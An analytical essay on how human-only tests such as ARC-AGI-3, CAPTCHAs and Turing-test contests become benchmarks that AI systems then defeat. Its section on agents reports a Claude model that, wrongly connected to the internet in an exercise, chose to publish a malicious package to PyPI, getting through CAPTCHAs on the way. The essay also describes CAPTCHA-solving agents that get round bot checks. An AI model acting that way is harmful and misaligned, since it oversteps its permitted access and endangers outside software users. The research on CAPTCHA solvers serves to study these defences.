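# Human-only tests that become benchmarks, and what the pattern predicts

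## What a human-only test is and how it turns into a target

A human-only test is a task that people can do and machines cannot, used to tell the two apart or to measure the gap between them. Examples include the distorted words on website sign-up pages, Turing-test contests, detectors of AI-written text, and puzzles that are easy for people. Researchers, companies or spammers set out to beat many of these tests, and machines eventually passed them.

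ARC-AGI-3 is a recent and unusually fast case. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds puzzles to track AI progress, released it in March 2026 as 135 small video games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that members of the public had solved every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. That September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

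### Two pass rates

The capability gap on a human-only test is the rate at which people pass minus the rate at which machines pass. If people pass 90% of the time and the best program passes 1% of the time, the gap is 89 percentage points.

In 2003 von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, in *CAPTCHA*, precisely defined a human-only test for guarding websites. At least a share α of the human population must pass with probability greater than β, and any program that passes with probability greater than η must amount to a solution of a problem that AI researchers agree is hard and that no current program solves. Only trials with people can establish the first condition. According to the paper, nobody can prove the second, because if the brain is itself a mechanism, a program that passes the test already exists. The machine pass rate therefore always describes the programs available at a given date.

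Both rates also depend on choices that the headline figures don't show. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put people at 100% and the most capable AI models of the day at 0.26%. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the 100% means that at least two people on a panel of around ten solved each game. In the public part of those data, 342 attempts at 25 games produced 145 complete solutions, a pass rate of 42%. The AI figure instead measures efficiency. For each level, it divides a human baseline number of moves by the number the model needed and squares the result, so a model that takes ten times as many moves as the baseline gets 1% for that level.

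In *momom2's shortform*, a pseudonymous critic called the contrast between human and model scores "basically p-hacking", a product of the scoring rules. The complaint is partly right, because the two figures measure different things and a like-for-like gap would have been far smaller than 100 points. But the scoring cannot explain the whole gap. The foundation stopped a model once it had used five times the human number of moves on a level. A model that finished every level at that limit would still have scored about 4%, so scores under 1% mean that the models never finished most of the levels.

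The machine rate also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model memory, tools and a way to act. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. It scored 62.7% with the plainer harness that ARC Prize uses to compare all developers on equal terms.

### Gate, yardstick and evidence

People use human-only tests to keep machines out of something, to measure how far machines have come, and as evidence that a machine has or lacks some quality, such as general intelligence. One test can serve all three purposes, but it stops working for each at a different time and in a different way.

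Suppose a website uses a test as a gate to its sign-up page. People pass 90% of the time, machines pass 1% of the time, and half of all visitors are machines. Of 2,000 visitors, 900 people and 10 machines get in, so a visitor who passes has a 98.9% chance (900 in 910) of being a person. Now suppose machines improve until they pass 60% of the time, and nothing else changes. The site admits 900 people and 600 machines, so the chance falls to 60%, even though machines still pass 30 percentage points less often than people.

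What matters for a gate is the ratio of the two pass rates more than the difference between them:

odds that a visitor who passes is a person = (people ÷ machines among visitors) × (human pass rate ÷ machine pass rate)

In the example, the ratio of pass rates drops from 90 to 1.5. If the ratio reaches 1, passing the test gives no information about whether a visitor is human.

The formula also shows how much the result depends on the share of attempts made by machines. Retrying costs a script's operator almost nothing, so machines may make far more than half of the attempts. If they make 99 in 100, the original rates of 90% and 1% leave only a 48% chance that a pass came from a person. Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005), in *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, used the same two rates to make this point, and asked that scripts succeed no more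 than once in 10,000 attempts. That stricter rate would raise the chance to 98.9%. Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, thought the goal too ambitious, since random guesses can sometimes succeed, and counted a scheme as broken once an attacker answers 1% correctly. Under either standard, a test fails while machines are still much worse at it than people.

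A site can partly offset machines' progress by repeating the test. Von Ahn and colleagues showed that any positive gap can be brought arbitrarily close to 100 points if the visitor has to pass enough fresh rounds. With machines at 60%, the imaginary website would need eleven passes in a row to get back to 98.9%, but about 69% of human visitors would fail at least once. Requiring visitors to pass only some fraction of a longer series turns fewer people away but takes more of their time. The number of rounds needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap of 30 points requires about nine times as many rounds as a gap of 89.

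A test used to compare machines is more robust than one they are supposed to fail, because they only have to get different scores. It stops being useful when the best systems all score near the top. This has happened to ordinary benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a score, which developers use to compare systems) such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) observes that several leading models have passed 90 on MMLU, and that reports on recent ones, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, give no score for either benchmark. Indian models have their strongest results on these two benchmarks, so their developers have no scores from those recent models to compare with their own. The study cautions that a missing score does not prove a benchmark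 is no longer useful, since a developer may have left it out for reasons of cost or positioning.

Using a test as evidence is the most delicate of its uses, because it means inferring what a machine is from what it did. ARC Prize presented its human data as the "receipt" for the statement that artificial general intelligence, a system able to learn any skill as efficiently as a person, had not arrived. When GPT-6 Astra then beat the human baseline, ARC Prize did not conclude that it had arrived, and pointed out that it had made clear at the launch that a top score would not prove general intelligence. These positions are consistent, since passing a test may be necessary for a quality without being sufficient. But a pass then settles less than the earlier failures seemed to, because the machine may have acquired the quality or may have passed without it. To tell which, one needs to know how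 the machine passed as well as its score. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* paper, for instance, attributes part of the progress on two earlier sets of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, to training on very similar material, "either incidentally or intentionally".

### How a test becomes a target

An optimization target is a score that developers or attackers try to raise by training, prompting or building tools. A human-only test tends to become one because a wide gap between human and machine ability is interesting in itself. Spammers also benefit from passing tests meant to keep bots out, and developers gain prestige and sometimes money from high benchmark scores. ARC Prize, for example, announced ARC-AGI-3 with more than $2 million in prizes and the stated goal of closing the gap between human and artificial intelligence.

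Some designers welcomed this from the start. Von Ahn and colleagues wanted their tests to rely on useful problems, so that anyone who broke a test would advance the field. They thought that stating an unsolved problem precisely would get it solved sooner, and said that researchers had eventually solved most AI problems that were stated precisely and publicized.

Developers can raise a test score in quite different ways. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a training loop in which a model invents puzzles like those in the test, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and learns from the reasoning that worked, repeating this for millions of puzzles if needed. OpenAI instead left its model GPT-5.6 unchanged and modified the harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the score tripled when the model could retain its reasoning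 and compress long histories. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, gives a reason to doubt that either kind of gain reflects a broader ability.

### Defeat and saturation

A test is defeated when the best machine matches the stated human baseline under the test's own rules. A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best systems from one another. Writers often confuse the two, but only defeat involves a comparison with people.

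Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are statistically alike and close to its ceiling. This definition doesn't refer to human performance, and they note that models which have all reached human level may still differ measurably. To measure how alike the scores are, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then compute an index, exp(−R²), which runs from 0 for clearly separated scores to 1 for identical ones. They count an index of 0.7 or above as high.

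On ARC-AGI-3, defeat and saturation were separate events, less than three months apart. In ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6 had a score of 99.95% on 2 September 2026, and the next-best model had 35%. The test had been defeated, at least in the more generous harness, but the index was practically zero. By 20 November the five best entries scored between 97.46% and 100%, which gives an index of about 0.82 when calculated with the 55 games that the foundation uses to test commercial models.

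ARC-AGI-1 is more saturated. Ten entries on the list tie at 98.5%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the two people who tried the test's private tasks scored 97% and 98%. Two of the ten entries are GPT-6 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are 65 points apart on ARC-AGI-3, a difference the older test doesn't show.

The index can also be high when scores are very low. The four models on ARC-AGI-3's leaderboard at its release scored between 0.10% and 0.50%, and the same formula gives them an index of 0.98. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and say a benchmark may recover from it when a new kind of model arrives. Their finding that 29 of 60 language benchmarks show high saturation therefore counts benchmarks whose leading models score close together, and models may not have mastered all of them.

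The shelf life of a test is the time from its first use to its defeat, and it depends on the rules for taking the test. For ARC-AGI-3 it was a little over five months if we count the harness that carried GPT-6 Astra's reasoning forward. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score on the standard harness in early December was 81.2%, so under that rule the test is still unbeaten.

### The pattern as a claim that could be false

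A website's distorted-word puzzle is the simplest example of a capability-gated safeguard, a protection that works only while an AI system cannot do a particular thing. AI developers rely on similar safeguards, for example when they treat a model as safe to release because it failed a test of some dangerous skill. If AI systems come to pass human-only tests in a regular pattern, the history of those tests may help estimate how long such safeguards last.

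That use requires a claim that observations could contradict. Von Ahn and colleagues noted that many AI researchers expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually, but no observation can count against that expectation because it has no date. In 2005, Chellapilla and colleagues forecast that the range of puzzles easy enough for people but too hard for programs would shrink over time, because attackers would improve and people would not. Researchers could check that forecast each year.

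One testable version of the pattern is that once a human-only test becomes an optimization target, machines reach the human baseline while people still depend on the test, and they reach it sooner than if nobody had targeted it. Either part could be wrong on its own. A test that still showed a wide gap after well-funded teams had attacked it for many years under fixed rules would be evidence against the first part, and a substantial number of such tests would refute it. It would also count against the first part if a test's owners kept restoring the gap by redesigning the test without making it harder for people. The second part would be in doubt if machines reached the human baseline as quickly on tests nobody had targeted as on the famous ones. General progress in AI would then be the better explanation, and a developer would gain nothing by keeping a test obscure.

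The way cases are collected can also bias the count. Tests become well known partly because machines passed them in a striking way, so a list drawn up from memory will contain too many of those. A fair count has to include the tests that machines have not yet passed, and ideally starts from a list someone made before the outcomes were known.

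## CAPTCHAs, which use an unsolved AI problem as a gate

A CAPTCHA is a program that generates and grades tests that most people pass but current computer programs fail. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Websites use CAPTCHAs to stop scripts from doing things in bulk, such as registering free email accounts or voting in polls. In November 1999, the website Slashdot asked its readers which university had the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and every other school got fewer than 1,000.

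### The 2003 definition

Von Ahn and colleagues use α and β to set how well people must do on a CAPTCHA, and η to limit how well a program can do without solving a hard AI problem. To make that limit exact, they define an AI problem as a set of instances, a probability distribution over them, and a function that gives the right answer to each. A program is a (δ, τ) solution if it answers a randomly drawn instance correctly with probability at least δ and never takes longer than τ.

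A test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if people pass it as required and a method exists for turning any program that beats η into a (δ, τ) solution of some hard problem. Cryptographers call such a method a reduction. They can prove that breaking a cipher would amount to, say, factoring a number that nobody knows how to factor, although they cannot prove that the cipher is unbreakable.

A CAPTCHA's code must be public, so that an attacker knows everything except the random choices made in each round. This excludes some tests that would have worked in practice. Von Ahn and colleagues imagine a test in which the user sees a paragraph from a secret book or one written by a machine, and has to say whether it makes sense. Programs of the time would have failed, but an attacker with the book would have beaten the test without advancing AI. The designer also needs a way to generate instances and their answers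 automatically, which many hard problems don't offer. Distorted pictures do, because the program distorts a clean picture whose label it already has.

How much a reduction proves varies a good deal. In one of the paper's designs, PIX, the visitor sees a distorted picture and has to name what is in it. A program that passes can label distorted pictures, which is the hard problem itself. Another design, MATCHA, shows two pictures and asks whether one is a distorted copy of the other. If the test draws on N pictures, a program that passes with probability η yields a program that recovers the original from a distorted copy with probability of at least

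η ÷ (1 + 2N(1 − η))

With 1,000 pictures and a pass rate of 99%, that comes to 4.7%. Guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, so the attacker has certainly learned something, but few people would call the problem solved.

### The win-win argument

Von Ahn and colleagues argued that a CAPTCHA benefits somebody whether or not it survives. The 2003 paper contains two versions of the argument, which differ in what a broken test is good for. The version in its abstract concerns covert communication:

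1. The test rests on the problem of recovering or labelling pictures after distortion.
2. If no program solves this problem, the test separates people from computers.
3. If some program solves it, two people can use that program to hide messages in ordinary pictures, even when a censor distorts every picture on its way.
4. So either there is a working test or there is a covert channel.

A proof supports the third premise. Sender and receiver share a secret key that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every picture label, with a fresh assignment for each place in the sequence. To send a 1, the sender draws a picture at random and sends it if its label stands for 1. Otherwise, the sender draws another and sends that one, whatever its label stands for. An onlooker cannot distinguish the result from a random series of pictures. The censor may distort the pictures but must leave them recognizable to people,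 because innocent correspondents use the same channel. The receiver's program labels each picture, looks up its bit and takes a majority vote of the bits.

If the program labels a picture correctly with probability δ, and two random pictures share a label with probability c, each picture gives the right bit with probability ½ + δ(1 − c)/4. For δ = 0.8 and c = 0.05, this is 69%, and a vote over 101 pictures is wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

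This version holds up logically but offers little benefit. Breaking the test helps people who want to hide messages, but the website still loses its gate. This version also requires a program that can actually label distorted pictures.

The version in the paper's introduction is more attractive:

1. The test rests on an AI problem that is useful in its own right.
2. Anyone who breaks the test has solved that problem.
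3. So either the test separates people from computers or a useful problem has a solution.

The argument here depends mainly on the second premise, which is in tension with the first. A reduction is easiest to prove when the problem is narrow, such as reading words distorted in exactly the way one company distorts them, but solving such a narrow problem may be of little use to anyone else. Yahoo!'s sign-up test was this narrow. By 2002, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had a program that passed it about 80% of the time. Von Ahn and colleagues welcomed the result as progress in reading text, but they acknowledged that no proof connected passing Yahoo!'s test with reading text distorted in other ways, so they had to rely on Mori and Malik's word for the wider progress.

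Many later breaks fit the premise even less well. In *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues describe many programs that were each trained to solve one type of visual puzzle. They note that a CAPTCHA company can respond at very low cost by switching to a new type, or even to different pictures of the same type. If those programs had solved the underlying vision problem, new pictures would not have stopped them.

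Paid human solvers are a plainer counterexample. The argument assumes that a test either holds or is beaten by a program, but an attacker can also pay a service to pass each puzzle to a human worker. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, cite earlier measurements of these services: workers solved 80–90% of puzzles on the first try, took a few seconds to a few tens of seconds, and cost 0.5 to 2 US cents per puzzle. At one cent per puzzle and 85% accuracy, an attacker could pass the CAPTCHAs for 10,000 fake accounts at a cost of about $118, without solving any AI problem. The CAPTCHA has worked in the narrow sense that a human passed it, but the site's operators wanted to know that whoever opened the account was not opening thousands of them.

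Paid human solvers also limit the value of a perfect test. Wang and colleagues estimated that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, cost less than 10 cents per success on the puzzles it was good at, and ten to a hundred times as much on those it was bad at. An attacker facing those prices would hire people for the difficult puzzles, so even a CAPTCHA that no machine could pass would add only a cent or two to the cost of each entry.

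### From distorted words to behaviour scores

The search engine AltaVista built the first practical CAPTCHA to stop scripts from registering web pages in bulk. It showed slightly distorted characters, which its designers meant only to defeat off-the-shelf software for reading printed text. Yahoo!'s test was a simplified form of Gimpy, a puzzle from von Ahn's group that asked people to read distorted words against a cluttered background. After Mori and Malik broke it, designers kept using text for about a decade and made the letters harder to separate.

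Google ended most of the remaining confidence in text CAPTCHAs. In 2013 and 2014 its researchers reported that a neural network built to read house numbers in Street View photographs could also read the hardest category of reCAPTCHA, Google's own distorted-text test, with 99.8% accuracy. Of all the breaks, this one comes closest to the win-win promise, because reading house numbers is useful for making maps. But events happened in the reverse of the order the argument describes, since Google wanted the house numbers for its own purposes and broke the test as a by-product.

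Designers moved on to picture grids, in which the visitor clicks every square that contains, say, a traffic light. *Reasoning under Vision* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2025) traces CAPTCHAs from distorted text to picture tests such as Asirra, which machine learning later broke, and on to puzzles that require logic and several steps. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 shows no puzzle and scores visitors on signals such as mouse movements, typing and browsing history. Wang and colleagues note that researchers have since trained programs to imitate human interaction well enough to get past behaviour-based checks too.

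Individual formats therefore failed, some within a few years, but CAPTCHAs as a whole stayed in use. Wang and colleagues put the number of commercial websites with a CAPTCHA at more than ten million. How long Yahoo!'s test lasted is a separate question from how long CAPTCHAs last, because a company can replace a broken puzzle with a new one. Vendors could keep doing this while each break worked on only one format and a new format took less effort to create than to break.

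### A solver for formats it has never seen

General-purpose models changed that balance. Teoh and colleagues presented Halligan, a CAPTCHA solver built on a vision-language model, at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. The model takes both pictures and text as input, and the solver needs no training on the type of puzzle it faces. They tested it on 2,600 challenges from 26 types of visual CAPTCHA that were sold commercially and used by popular websites. Halligan solved 1,577 of them, or 60.7%.

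They also tested it outside the laboratory for 30 days, in services that normally pass puzzles to paid workers. It solved 70.6% of previously unseen challenges. Real traffic may contain a larger share of easy puzzles than the benchmark, whose makers picked types that they thought demanded human-level intelligence.

The project's website for *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* breaks down the 1,023 failures. In 488 of them, Halligan chose badly between candidate answers, a step it left to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Another 280 were near misses, such as a count that was off by one or a slider that was a few pixels off. Supporting vision software caused 218, and misread instructions only 37. Nearly half of the failures came from a component that developers have since replaced with much stronger models, so 60.7% is best read as a figure for 2025. Halligan needed a median of 4.5 seconds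 to work out an answer and 6.3 seconds to enter it, which is within the 3.1 to 42 seconds that people take, so its speed did not distinguish it from a person.

The 60.7% pass rate is for a single try, but websites usually let a visitor who fails try another puzzle, up to some limit. If a solver passes each try with probability p and the tries are independent, its chance of passing at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For three tries at 60.7%, that is 1 − 0.393³, or about 94%. Retries also help people, but they have less room to improve. Someone who passes 90% of single tries would pass at least once in three tries 99.9% of the time, so the ratio of human to machine pass rates falls from about 1.5 to 1.06. Requiring several passes has the opposite effect and raises the ratio.

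The 94% figure assumes that the tries are independent, which is unlikely when the average pools 26 types of puzzle. A failed try is evidence that the site is using a type the solver is bad at, and the next puzzle will probably be of the same type. Suppose a solver passes 85% of the time on seven sites in ten and 4% of the time on the other three. Its average is 60.7%, but in three tries it gets through only 73% of the time. If it always passed some types and never passed the rest, retries wouldn't help.

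Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by applying the formula to each type separately and checking it against actual repeated tries for some of them. The formula still assumes that a solver does no better on its third try than on its first. *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (Schneier, 2026) highlights a system that does improve, because it learns from the puzzles it meets. It reached 85.4% across 16 classes of puzzle and typically picked up an unfamiliar class after one or two encounters. In a simulated year, a CAPTCHA operator altered its images every month to defeat the system, which recovered each time. Such learning makes later tries more likely to succeed, so the independent-tries formula can underestimate an adaptive solver's chance of success as well as overestimate it.

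### The puzzles that stay hard

Wang and colleagues asked which formats still resist models that anyone can rent. They gave seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 18 types of puzzle from a public collection. Using the instructions a human visitor would see, the models got 42.3% right on average at the first try, and the strongest got 50–60%. Better-worded prompts raised the average by about one point. (GPT-5's score rose to 60.7%, which matches Halligan's by coincidence.)

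Scores differed sharply between types of CAPTCHA. The models averaged above 40% on eleven types, including recognizing animals, matching objects and following paths, and Wang and colleagues count these as broken. On six types the models stayed below 20%. GPT-5's score on one of the six, matching a rotation, rose from 0% to 50% when it saw two worked examples. The other five were clicking items in a given order, placing a dot, marking an area, adding up dice and selecting patches of an image. GPT-5 often described the right place in words but gave coordinates outside the accepted zone, or read each die correctly but got the sum wrong.

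Some of these results count as "hard" only by a lenient standard. The 40% threshold for calling a type broken is far higher than the 1% that Bursztein and colleagues used in 2011 or the one in 10,000 that Chellapilla and colleagues asked for. GPT-5 passed the ordered-clicking puzzle 10% of the time without examples and 25% with them, so that puzzle was broken by either of the older standards. The samples are also small. The collection holds a little over 300 puzzles of 20 types, or about fifteen per type. A model that fails all fifteen could still have a true pass rate of up to about 18%, at the 95% confidence level. Scores of zero on so few puzzles can show that a format is harder than others, but not that it is safe to use as a gate.

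Song and colleagues collected 1,839 puzzles in seven categories from real websites and tried ten models on them. The models averaged 15.7% without step-by-step reasoning, but this understates what the strongest models can do, since the ten include two small open models that solved nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 60% over the seven categories without step-by-step reasoning and 67% with it. Song and colleagues also used such models to build an agent for the task, with separate components to plan, check and carry out each answer. It reached 83.9%, within the range of the paid human workers.

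Song and colleagues then tried the agent on three types from the collection that Wang and colleagues had used. It scored 85% on clicking in a given order, one of the five types that Wang and colleagues call consistently hard. Part of the difference between the two teams' results may come from how they marked answers, since Song and colleagues report 55% on that type even for plain Gemini 2.5 Pro. The harness accounts for the rest. Wang and colleagues measured what a model can do when an attacker sends it only a picture and an instruction, but a website also has to withstand attackers who put in more work.

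*CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its solver beat an earlier one, Oedipus, by 9.2 to 12.3 percentage points when both used the same underlying models. The new solver still had the most difficulty with exact counting, positions on a continuous surface and steps in a fixed order. These weaknesses closely match those listed in December 2025, so the divide probably isn't just an accident of the models tested that year.

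Wang and colleagues advise websites to build on these weaknesses, for instance by asking visitors to find several small objects in a cluttered scene and click them in order, while keeping counts small so as not to burden people. Whether this can work for long depends on how much extra effort people will tolerate. If the only puzzles that still stop AI are ones people find tedious, designers will have restored the gap by making the test harder for people.

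### When the gate becomes a benchmark

In the early years, the people trying to beat CAPTCHAs were mostly spammers and security researchers. Developers of AI agents, which operate a browser on a user's behalf, now have a reason to beat them too, because a CAPTCHA can stop an agent from booking a ticket or filling in a form. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), the source of the puzzles that Wang and colleagues used, describes CAPTCHAs as a major roadblock for agents and turns 20 types of them into a benchmark. In May 2025, the best agent averaged 40%, which was 53.3 percentage points below people.

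In *MirrorCAPTCHA*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often CAPTCHAs would stop an agent in ordinary use. They grouped the CAPTCHAs on 2,095 websites from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, into 18 categories. They then simulated a visitor following links at random between the sites to estimate how often each category would appear. They weighted the scores by these estimates, so failing a common type of puzzle lowers a solver's score more than failing a rare one.

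The same paper that introduced the benchmark also describes a way to raise scores on it, by training a model on artificially generated CAPTCHAs. The resulting model is small, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but its weighted pass rate was 9.4% higher than that of the next best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the strongest general models that Wang and colleagues had tested seven months earlier.

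Other groups have also built CAPTCHA datasets for training AI. *CaptchaMind* (2026) introduces a set of 16,000 computer-generated puzzles in eight categories, annotated with the steps that lead to each answer, and describes it as the first CAPTCHA benchmark designed for large-scale training. *CaptchaArena* (2026) followed in September with another large dataset for training agents on interactive CAPTCHAs. These projects make the CAPTCHA an optimization target, with a public score and the training data to improve it. Von Ahn and colleagues had hoped for roughly this, but they probably did not expect training sets to appear while millions of websites still relied on the tests.

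### Agents that get stuck, and agents that succeed differently

A transcript released in September 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is evidence to the contrary. During a cybersecurity exercise, an outside partner's configuration error had connected Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to the open internet, although the instructions said there was no access. The model decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. To do this it needed an account, which required an email address.

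CAPTCHAs held the model up for a long time. *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs* (Dellinger, 2026) describes a puzzle that required it to pick the shape that did not match the others. The model kept going back over the images and questioning its answers until the challenge expired. At one point it spent half an hour on puzzles after it had already obtained the email address it needed. The data scientist Colin Fraser, who read the transcript, wrote that CAPTCHAs took up "like 95%" of it, which was an impression rather than a count. Anthropic's timeline places about a quarter of the session's 1,881 actions after the model had begun publishing its package, though the puzzles may well account for a larger share of the text than of the actions.

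The episode is good evidence that benchmark scores overstate how well a general agent performs in the field. Wang and colleagues had classed spotting the unusual picture as a broken CAPTCHA type, yet a much newer model repeatedly failed at it. The average score on a format is a poor guide to performance on its hardest versions, and a benchmark that hands a model the picture doesn't reproduce expiring challenges or windows that open unexpectedly. The puzzles delayed the model but did not keep it out. InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026) reports that it eventually got past the protection. According to Anthropic, the model registered an account and published three versions of the package, which 15 outside systems installed.

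More capable models may have a weakness with CAPTCHAs that simpler ones lack. Pogorelec (2026), in *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer*, reports on a solver that got the correct answer from a script in 0.006 seconds, but overrode it and lost 20 points as a result. Weaker models followed their instructions and kept the script's answer.

The companies that sell CAPTCHAs draw more confident conclusions. In a February post, hCaptcha (2026) maintained that its puzzles remained highly effective against bots and agents, partly because they slow attackers down and raise their costs. The company has an obvious interest in saying so. The claim is also more modest than the original idea of a CAPTCHA, because a puzzle can raise an attacker's costs without separating people from machines. The Mythos 5 case fits this modest claim quite well. The protection from the added cost depends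 on how much an entry is worth to the attacker and on the price of having a person solve the puzzle, which is a cent or two.

A site can also check how a visitor solves a puzzle, not only whether the answer is right. Song and colleagues had 20 people solve their whole benchmark through the same interface as the models. On every type of puzzle, their agent's clicks landed closer to the centres of the targets than people's did. The agent made more mistakes than a careful person might, but its precision could identify it as a machine even when it solves the puzzle.

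Roundtable, a company that sells bot detection, builds its product on that idea. Its *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* asserts that AI systems leave detectable signatures in the way they type and move the mouse, and that reCAPTCHA v3 fails to detect agents working in a real browser. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares five detection systems and reports significant differences between them. Because the comparison includes Roundtable's own product and four competitors' products, its ranking deserves little weight until someone without a competing product repeats the test.

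The observation is plausible, and the click data from Song and colleagues independently support it. But it describes a habit of current agents more than a limit on their ability. Nobody has had much reason to make an agent click less accurately, but developers and attackers will have one if websites start turning away visitors who click too accurately. Some companies are therefore turning to checks that don't depend on differences in ability or behavior, such as personhood credentials and browser attestation, in which the visitor's device certifies the software it runs.

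## Turing-test contests, where human judges are the test

Unlike a CAPTCHA, which a program grades, a Turing test relies on a human judge. The judge chats by text with an unseen partner and then decides whether it was a human or a machine. There is no answer key, and the difficulty depends on what the judge asks and how the judge expects machines to behave. A machine can therefore do well by avoiding the behavior the judge expects of machines, whatever its other abilities.

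### Turing's game and his forecast

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game for three players. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and has to say which is which. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as when a man was playing.

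This criterion compares two error rates and sets no pass mark. The numbers people usually quote come from a forecast later in Turing's paper. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a prediction, not part of the criterion. A machine that only just fulfilled it would fool 30% of interrogators, while one they could not tell from a person would fool about half. *Who are you?* also describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats and recognized bots only 60% of the time. Those bots did better than the forecast required but did not reach parity with people.

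Turing also saw that a machine might have to hide its abilities to play well. He expected it to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because fast, exact answers would give it away. In one of his sample dialogues, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives an answer that is 100 too low.

The game also has a two-party form, in which the judge questions a single witness. According to Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Turing compared this form to an oral exam and in 1952 described a version with a jury. Jones and Bergen (2026) explain in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that the three-party form is probably harder for a machine, because the judge can compare the machine directly with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human. In the two-party form, a judge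 might take almost everyone for human, so a machine's score means little without real people's scores under the same conditions.

In an earlier two-party study by the same researchers, judges took GPT-4, an OpenAI model, for a human 54% of the time, which the researchers counted as a pass. But judges took real people for human 67% of the time, so GPT-4 trailed them by 13 percentage points. In a three-party game, by contrast, a rate of 50% means parity, because every win for the machine is a loss for the person.

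### The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

In 1991 Hugh Loebner started a yearly contest for the most human-like program. Stuart Shieber, a referee at the first contest, describes it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). Ten members of the public with no special knowledge of computing chatted with six programs and two people. They ranked all eight from least to most human and marked where they thought the programs ended and the people began. The organizers knew that no program could handle an open conversation, so they limited each one to a single topic and forbade judges to use "trickery or guile".

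Joseph Weintraub won by choosing "whimsical conversation" as his program's topic. The program often repeated a judge's words with the pronouns swapped, a technique from the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. Such replies would have looked like failures on any other topic, but here they could pass for whimsy. Five of the ten judges classified the program as human. Three judges mistook a woman who was a Shakespeare expert for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know that much. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish, which the rules did not allow, to see if the program repeated it later.

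Shieber objected that the contest rewarded "cheap tricks" such as dodging questions and inserting typing errors. He argued that a prize helps a technology only if it has a clear purpose and a goal just beyond what people can already do. As an example, he imagined a yearly prize for human flight founded in 1492. The first winner had big springs on his shoes, and since nobody could invent the wing in twelve months, the next year's contestants brought bigger springs. Loebner replied that his contest was needed to measure the state of the art, according to *Intelligent Conversational Bot for Massive Online Open Courses (MOOCs)* (2016). The contest could do so only if it ranked better language technology above better tricks, and the first winner of Loebner's contest is evidence that it did not.

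The organizers later dropped the restriction on topics, and in 2004 they adopted the three-party form. Programs still posed as characters with an excuse for odd answers after the restriction was dropped. *Human-Computer Conversation* reports that the 1998 winner claimed to be a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. The last contest took place in 2019.

The best-known claim of a pass before language models came in 2014, when the University of Reading held a separate contest and announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Its developers presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made judges more tolerant of its limited conversation. Temtsin and colleagues object that the organizers treated 30%, a figure from Turing's forecast, as his pass mark. Weintraub's program had already fooled half its judges in 1991, so reaching 30% means little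 on its own. Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test until the prize committee threatened to sue.

Shieber expected real progress to come from basic research, which might produce a dramatic demonstration at an unpredictable time. That is close to what happened, since the systems that eventually reached parity were general-purpose language models, and decades of contest entries seem to have contributed little to them. The Loebner Prize is therefore a poor example of a test that was passed sooner because people targeted it.

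### The Jones and Bergen experiments

Jones and Bergen released their study as a preprint in 2025 and published it in the journal PNAS in May 2026. They ran the same five-minute, three-party test with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and then chose which was the person. Another 205 people from Prolific later took part in a 15-minute version, for a total of 489.

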